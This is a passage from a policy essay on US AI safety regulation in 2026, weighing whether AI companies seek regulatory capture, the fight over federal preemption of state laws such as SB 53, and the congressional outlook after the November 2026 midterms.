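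The current proposals do not fit well with the suspicion that AI companies want to use regulation to crush small rivals. If complying with a safety law cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it and one with $500 million would spend 2 percent, so the law would favour the larger company. But the main state laws put most of their duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which leaves a start-up with $20 million largely untouched. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It expresses more concern that other groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, would use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

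More plausibly, companies support a mild federal law to escape stricter state ones. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI. In June 2026 it published a federal framework that would strengthen the Commerce Department's AI testing office and require evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework lists obligations but leaves out earlier steps that many of them depend on. If Congress overrode state laws first and those steps took years, companies would face fewer rules in the meantime.

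A company's support for a rule is most informative when the rule would burden the company. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. Its funding of Public First is better evidence, since that group backs candidates who want to go further. But a developer that markets itself as careful might also profit from strict rules.

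The new version of the FRONTIER Act could provide a clearer test of what companies want. Those that mainly want safety and a national minimum should be able to support a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place, while those that mainly want to escape the state laws should oppose it or try to add a clause overriding them. Some firms will sincerely object to following several sets of rules, but they could show that this is their concern by accepting a federal law at least as strict as the toughest state's.

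Outsiders also need to see what companies say in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Semafor reported in 2026 that AI labs and campaign groups were commenting on a Senate bill whose text the public could not read, sponsored by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. According to Newsquawk's (2026) one-line summary of a Punchbowl report, disagreements with Anthropic then put the bill on hold. If this is right, one company had enough influence to delay a bill sponsored by the majority leader, but we can't call it capture without knowing whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stricter or looser. Publishing companies' comments on draft bills would settle many questions of this kind.

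Opponents of regulation have private interests too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an industry can use the accusation of capture to block rules. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that make this accusation. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has billions invested in AI start-ups, so it stands to gain if Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place. Since companies on either side of a safety law may be acting in their own interest, officials have to judge the law on its merits.

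### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both were elected with Public First's help. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

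The result was probably not mainly a vote on AI safety. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

The new Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without Republican help, but it can't easily pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

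Some Republicans want safety rules. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Cruz says he wants legislation on catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. Josh Hawley has joined the Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. The White House's March framework had quite different priorities. According to AP, it called on Congress to protect children, intellectual property and electricity prices, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI.

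Democratic proposals range much more widely. According to Crowell & Moring, Ted Lieu wants developers to keep a working "kill switch" for their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Lori Trahan, who worked with Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, is adding audits and disclosure for AI that helps build new AI. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes, so she may go ahead without him.

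Congress has not settled whether a federal law should override state ones. In June, Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), 20 campaign groups urged the Senate, as minimum conditions, to let states go further than Congress and to have the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. If Congress does nothing, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect as planned and other states can add their own. The companies that most want a single national law therefore have a growing reason to accept a strict one.
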